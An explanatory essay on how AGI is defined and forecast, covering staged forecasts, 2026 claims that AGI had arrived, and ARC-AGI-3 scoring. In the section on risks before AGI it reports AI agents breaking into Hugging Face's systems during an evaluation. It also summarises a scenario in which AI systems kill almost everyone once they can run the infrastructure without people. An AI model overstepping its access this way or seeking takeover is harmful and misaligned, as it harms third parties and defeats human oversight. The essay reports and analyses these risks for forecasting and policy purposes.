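According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Kokotajlo's forecast page then gave a median of December 2028 for SAR and November 2028 for TED-AI. The reader asked why SAR came second. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also match them at AI research, so by the coherence rule SAR should come no later than TED-AI. The discrepancy is only a month, and Kokotajlo may have adjusted one date by hand and not the other. But even a staged forecast can break the rule if the forecaster adjusts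 the stages separately at the end.

The same reader quoted the simulation's results with the uplift method alone. Those results put the chance of an automated coder at 10% by November 2026 and 90% by May 2031, a range of four and a half years. For SAR, the same range ran from April 2027 to September 2036, more than nine years. The date of each later stage depends on the uncertain dates of the stages before it and has uncertainty of its own, so the dates for TED-AI and ASI are less certain than the date for the automated coder.

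The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they are not forecasts of what will happen. Anyone who expects a serious pause should give later dates, even if they accept everything in the simulation.

The forecasts have also been unstable. The simulation published in December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous one, mainly because the forecasters had improved how they modelled AI's effect on AI research, rather than because of new evidence about AI. Four months later, they had moved their median dates more than a year earlier because of faster progress in coding.

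### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's goals follow a similar sequence. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. The intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities.

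An assistant that needs somebody to define its tasks is closer to Ngo's t-AGI, restricted to one field, than to any stage in the AI Futures Project's sequence, because it has not replaced a coding staff, let alone a research team. The automated researcher sounds more like SAR, but SAR must have the taste of the best human researcher. A company could automate research at the level of its median researcher and still want to keep its best ones, in which case it would not have reached SAR.

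OpenAI's target for the researcher is about nine months earlier than the median for SAR that the reader quoted. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI is more optimistic than Kokotajlo, because a company can set a target it has only a 30% chance of meeting.

### When the order fails

Neither sequence includes the typical bar. The AI Futures Project tracks the abilities that speed up AI research, which don't include judging which of two cars in a picture is bigger. An AI could therefore replace every programmer and researcher at a company and still fail Legg's two-phase test. Even TED-AI might fail the test, because TED-AI has to match experts at only "virtually all" tasks.

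TED-AI is much closer to the bar set by what people can achieve at their best, though matching today's top experts is easier than matching the greatest feats in history. But the simulation is also weakest at this threshold. The AI Futures Project calls its method for converting research ability into general ability very rough.

Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, start their sequence with general ability at the typical human level. They then describe four routes to ASI, which can operate at the same time: more computing power, a new kind of AI, large groups of AIs working together, and AI that improves AI. They think a weak form of AI self-improvement may already have begun, with today's models helping to make training data for their successors.

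The right order depends on whether AI research requires the ordinary abilities that AI still lacks. Continual learning is probably the most important case. Legg cited it as a reason the AI of 2025 fell short of minimal AGI, and Kokotajlo considers it one of the two most plausible obstacles to further progress, along with the amount of data AI needs. A human researcher may spend months on a project and learn from every failed experiment. If AI must learn in the same way to replace that researcher, automating research would also remove a major obstacle to reaching the typical bar. Other ordinary abilities, such as counting the lines in a diagram, seem much less important for research, so AI could automate research and still lack them.

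There is some evidence that AI could automate research first. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a horizon of only hours or days at 90% reliability. An AI like that could write enormous programs and still make mistakes that would surprise us in a person. Halstead also mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks whose answers testers could check. If these results hold up on messier research, AI might have good taste before it fully automates coding, which would make the gap between AC and SAR very short.

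Automated research might also shorten Legg's gap, because thousands of AI systems could work on the remaining ordinary failures and on exceptional abilities at the same time. AI might then pass the typical and potential bars within months of each other. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously needs two branches instead of one sequence. For example, they might give a 60% chance that AI automates research before it reaches the typical bar, with about a year between the two bars, and a 40% chance that it reaches the typical bar first, with a gap of three to six years.

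### Risks that arrive before AGI

If AI can be dangerous before it reaches either threshold, forecasting AGI may distract people from what they most need to know. An AI could help someone break into a computer network without being able to learn a card game. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR reported that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack was the same security problem whether or not those agents counted as AGI.

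Large economic effects could also come first. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. AI work that only the richest companies can afford now would become cheap even if AI gained no new abilities.

Sarma and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare plans and tie them to concrete triggers. They suggest reconsidering any assumption that AGI is far away if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They regard how much AI speeds up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. For security, they recommend checking whether a new ability changes an existing danger, for example by shifting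 the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity.

Legg would accept much of this. He told Fry on the Google DeepMind podcast that a single scale is not enough, because society could misjudge both the uses and the dangers of an AI with uneven abilities. Without waiting for minimal AGI, Google DeepMind tests whether its models will help with biological weapons or hacking, and it may withhold a model because of the results.

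Specific capabilities need definitions too. The trigger about software projects doesn't specify a success rate or a kind of project. If Redwood Research's prediction is right, AI could meet this trigger in 2026 on easily checked tasks at 50% reliability and still be far from meeting it at 90%. The companies that could measure the trigger about AI research may not want to publish their results.

A list of specific capabilities also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and some dangers arise only when an AI can do many different things. In the more pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems kill almost everyone, but not until 2030. Lifland explains on AXRP that they wait until they are almost certain to survive without people. They would then have to run power stations, chip factories and everything else that computers depend on, so an AI that was brilliant at hacking but bad at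 a few essential jobs would still need people. A general threshold, together with a forecast for robots, would therefore be much more useful than a forecast of hacking ability for predicting when this danger begins.

Breadth also matters to people who have to plan for how AGI would affect ordinary life. Legg told the heads of leading British universities that every department, from law to medicine, should consider what AGI would mean for its subject. Universities can't prepare for changes across so many subjects by following one ability at a time.

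For safeguards, however, specific capabilities should come first. A government that waited for AGI before protecting hospitals against AI hackers would act too late, and it could learn nothing about next year's attacks from a median forecast of 2040 for full AGI.

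## Has any AI system already reached the typical human level?

Several prominent people said in 2026 that AGI already existed. They used very different standards, and two of the best-known claims included no standard.

### Who said AGI had arrived, and what they meant

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, first said that AGI had been achieved in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Geo News (2026), Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." But he had in mind something like an AI creating an app that attracts millions of users and soon fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such AIs building Nvidia at zero.

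This is a poor test of what people can typically do, for the same reasons as the challenge to make a million dollars that Legg criticised. If thousands of AIs each released an app and one happened to become popular, that would also prove little.

In February, the journal *Nature* had published a more careful case in a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They argued that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. They used AGI to mean the flexible competence of an individual person, not the combined abilities of humanity.

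Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious in the spring. R&D World quotes him as saying that he was "70 to 80% there" and that AI still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expected AGI within a couple of years, meaning an AI that even at its worst could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer well enough. This standard is about as strict as the typical human level because it depends on what the AI does worst, but it leaves out everything people do away from a computer.

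When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he stressed Astra's ability to work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. Within days, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which promotes AGI research, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

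### Does it matter that nobody can do everything?

Erika Johnson, in an account for the university, explains how Chen and his co-authors reached their conclusion. They look for breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation
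- Expert level: gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs

Some researchers think today's best models have reached the expert level. They do not require the superhuman level for AGI because few people reach it either, so they reject defining AGI by what people can achieve at their best.

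Their strongest argument is that we should not demand more of machines than of people. No individual has mastered every task, so an AI should not have to either. People have false memories and biases, so an AI's tendency to make things up should not disqualify it. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so an AI should not need a body.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects AGI to be perfect, but it doesn't show that AI meets the typical bar, because Legg's test only includes tasks that people can typically do. Some people can't do algebra or write a decent letter, but almost everyone can learn how a new colleague likes to work and remember it months later. An AI that can't do this doesn't meet the bar, even if it can win an olympiad medal.

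Chen and his co-authors could reply that some people can't do it either. Henry Molaison was almost unable to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still reason and hold a conversation, and few would deny that he was intelligent. So a mind can be generally intelligent without being able to do everything that people typically can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment slips from general intelligence to AGI. Molaison's case shows why the difference matters. The comment gives good reasons to call current models generally intelligent, but Legg's minimal AGI requires more than general intelligence.

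Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. People are different, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their mathematical ability intact. Agüera y Arcas's claim explains why language models can attempt so many tasks, but not how well they will do them.

Astra's results are broad. The AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench. None of these scores alone shows how Astra compares with a typical person. Most people could not solve a single FrontierMath problem, so Astra's score there is far above the typical level. But 41.4% on AutomationBench could be good or bad, depending on how people do on the same tasks.

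The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. OpenAI says that a more capable internal model produced the company's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and that Astra was then used to formalise and check it.

### Learning a game without instructions

The best independent evidence for Brockman's claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven controls. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

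The score depends on how many actions the AI needs to finish each level. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

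On ARC-AGI-3, the best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in September, but its score depended heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses.

| Harness | What Astra keeps between moves | Best score | Score with reasoning effort set to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | 35.2% |
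| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long conversations compressed | 99.9% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing Astra with its rivals. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison instead set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the standard one. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled its score.

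For a comparison with people, 99.9% is the more relevant figure, because people remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after every move and has to rebuild it from its notes, so the test partly measures how well it takes notes. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with the standard harness anyway. That is reasonable to want from an AI, but people did not have to play under the same restriction.

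### Who set the human baseline?

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but that does not mean that a typical person could. It recruited 486 members of the public and tested them in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

A typical player often failed to finish the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. In 15 of those games, fewer than half of the players reached the end.

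The scoring uses only the people who succeeded. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed it, and players who got stuck earlier don't count. In one game with eight levels, the middle player out of eleven completed six. Because later levels count for more, that player could have scored at most 58% on the game, however efficiently they played:

(1 + 2 + … + 6) / (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 21 / 36

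ARC Prize tested Astra on private games that are harder than the public ones, so even Astra's score of 62.7% may be better than a typical person's. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and that baseline excludes the people who struggled most.

Some of the people who failed could probably have succeeded if they had kept trying. They had up to 30 minutes for each game, but half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes. ARC Prize paid $5 for each finished game, so it made sense to abandon a hard game and try an easier one. The completion rates measure what people did in that session, which may be well below what they could do.

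The result could also overstate Astra's ability to learn, because OpenAI could have trained it on many similar games. Outsiders have no easy way to check. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour codes correctly without being told them. The private games differ from the public ones to make such preparation less useful, but it might still help.

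The Astra run that scored 99.9% on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game, not counting bonuses. Astra would therefore not yet meet a definition of AGI that requires AI to work as cheaply as people.

Astra seems to have reached or passed the typical human level at learning this kind of game, but the games have fixed rules and clear endings. ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress" and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. Before Astra, ARC Prize had announced that "We do not yet have AGI" and called its human results "the receipt". The two statements are consistent because a large gap between people and AI at one ordinary ability is enough to rule out AGI, while closing that gap doesn't show that AI matches people at every other ability.

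### What people may still do better

Todd made a list of other abilities in reply to people who said that Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. He thought AI was worse than almost all humans at:

- managing a project that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom
- finding its way around by sight, even on simple websites
- dealing with people who are trying to cheat it
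- learning from experience over more than about a week
- knowing how confident to be in what it says

An AI with any one of these weaknesses would fail Legg's test. But Todd wrote before Astra came out, and some of his evidence is out of date. He said the best models couldn't beat Pokémon, a video game that children can finish. By July, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed*. Astra's results on computer use also suggest that it is much better at navigating websites than the models Todd had in mind.

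Continual learning, one of the weaknesses Legg named in 2025, is probably the best remaining reason to doubt that AI meets the typical bar. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can learn something that takes a person half an hour at most, whereas a new employee keeps learning for months. The Provider Adapter helps Astra remember more of one long conversation, but it does not retrain the model. An AI could keep notes between jobs, which might be enough to remember a client's preferences. It is less clear that notes could replace the judgement people develop by doing a job many times.

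We know less about another of those weaknesses, visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point. ARC-AGI-3 is little help here, because its designers wanted the games to be hard to reason about, not hard to see. A fairer test would give people and AI the same pictures. *VISTA* (2026) reports that 16 adults who took BabyVision, a test of simple visual puzzles, got 95% right on the mazes and 89.5% on puzzles about connecting lines. They all had degrees, so they may not be typical, but even they made quite a few mistakes. An AI that sometimes miscounts lines therefore falls short of people only if it miscounts more often than they do.

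Long tasks are also difficult to judge. The latest reported time horizon is about a working week, but it is for software, and a time horizon usually means the length of task at which the AI succeeds only half the time. Most people could not do these projects at all, so an AI that fails half of them might still be above the typical human level at software. Decorating a bathroom would better test what people typically can do, but it is much harder to turn into a benchmark.

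Marcus's objection is simpler. He says these systems "do stupid things all the time". In a talk in October 2025, he gave examples of models failing to label the parts of an elephant and drawing five hands when asked for three. Legg's test is meant to find this kind of failure. But the models are now at least a year old, so somebody would need to repeat the tasks with Astra.

In his September reply to Huang, Marcus referred to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. According to the AGI Society, the two men would regard success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The list includes following the plot of a new film, which most people can do, but also writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. An AI that did the other seven tasks would still need one of those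 three to reach eight, so an AI could reach the typical human level and still fail this test.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he was confident people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" but Astra cannot. He may well be right, but he gave no example. To settle the question, a skilled team would have to search for such failures, as Legg proposed.

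### How Astra compares with each bar

| Bar | Criterion | Evidence | Verdict | What is unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Learn an unfamiliar game | Fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels | Met for ARC-AGI-3 games | Games with other people, or with spoken rules |
| Typical | Keep learning for months | Legg and Todd found earlier models weak | Not shown | Astra's progress in a real job |
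| Typical | Understand ordinary pictures | Legg gave examples of failures in 2025 | Not shown | Astra and typical adults on the same pictures |
| Typical | Finish long tasks reliably | Reported horizon of about a week, in software | Not shown | Everyday projects |
| Typical | Survive a long search for failures | Walsh expects it to fail | Not shown | The result of an independent search |
| Potential | Match the best people at everything | Exceptional results in mathematics, but no comparable record in most other fields | Not met | Original theories and great art |

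So it is still unclear whether Astra reaches the typical human level. Most of the known failures come from older models, so they don't show that Astra falls short. But under Legg's test, anyone who says AGI has arrived must rule out such failures, and neither Brockman nor Huang has tried to.

The potential bar is much easier to judge. Astra would have to match the best human work of every kind, and even Chen and his co-authors do not say that AI has reached their superhuman tier. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That counts against full AGI, but it doesn't show that Astra falls short of typical people, since most of them could not do Goertzel's work at any speed.

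### How the choice of standard decides the answer

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI by what they count as an achievement: performing well on tasks, replacing workers, having a balanced set of mental abilities, or learning efficiently. He thinks these are different quantities, not estimates of the same one. Someone who wants to claim that AGI has arrived can therefore look for the quantity on which AI does best.

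Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, the test and the reference group. A supporter could define AGI by learning efficiency, test Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and compare it with the benchmark's human players, in which case it would pass. A sceptic could compare Astra with median professionals and require it to do a month of work in each of their jobs, which it would very probably fail to do.

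The verdicts also go out of date. Aguilera Briones judged that AI did not meet learning-based definitions, drawing on a 2025 competition in which the best entry solved only 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. A definition based on ARC-AGI-3 alone would now be met. Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict on definitions based on economic work because he lacked evidence about how much labour AI could replace. Todd thinks such a definition is clearly unmet, since employers would still rather hire a person for most jobs.

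Even when a benchmark's tasks are fixed, its designers must choose which human performance to compare AI with. ARC Prize originally used the second-best human on each level, then switched to the median of those who completed it. It had good reason to switch, because one lucky player could distort the old baseline, and the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. But readers would get a very different impression from a headline that an AI was "better than the median player" than from one that it was "better than the second-best player".

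Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, similarly asks which humans OpenAI means when it describes AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and what the AI must be smarter at. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. This goes too far, because although people disagree about which definition to use, a single clear failure would be enough to show that Astra is not AGI by Legg's standard of what people can typically do.

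### When a declaration of AGI was worth money

For several years, a great deal of money depended on who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and in return OpenAI licensed it only "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that OpenAI's board would make that decision, and that Microsoft would have no rights to an AGI system. OpenAI could therefore have kept its most valuable technology from its biggest partner by declaring it AGI. The only published standard was in OpenAI's charter, which described outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" and left the board a lot of discretion.

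Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a later agreement reportedly replaced that judgement with the $100 billion profit test. The test required systems *able* to generate the profits, so applying it still took more than checking the company's accounts. It was also unrelated to either of Legg's bars.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. A verified declaration would have had these effects:

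- OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could sell access to its models through other cloud companies.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.

Microsoft would keep its licence for OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even if some of them were AGI. A declaration of AGI was therefore less dangerous for Microsoft than before, and the panel stopped OpenAI from making one alone. But OpenAI still had a financial reason to say it had built AGI, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

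The two companies replaced these terms on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will share revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. This is an inference, because the full contract is not public, but the new terms are hard to interpret any other way.

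Brockman spoke of the "AGI era" four months later, so OpenAI seems to have had nothing to gain from Microsoft by saying it, though it could still benefit from the publicity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".
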